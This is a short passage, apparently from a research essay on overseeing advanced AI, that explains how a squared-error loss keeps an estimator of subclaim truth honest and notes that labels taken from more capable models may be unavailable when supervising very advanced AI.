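where $y$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If a subclaim is true, a probability of 0.9 costs the estimator 0.01 and a probability of 0.1 costs it 0.81, so it has no reason to condemn a claim that it believes. The estimator nevertheless learned little, perhaps because the models were so small. This method also requires someone to supply $y$. Guan and Hou used the verdicts of more capable models, but a supervisor of very advanced AI might have no such model to ask.
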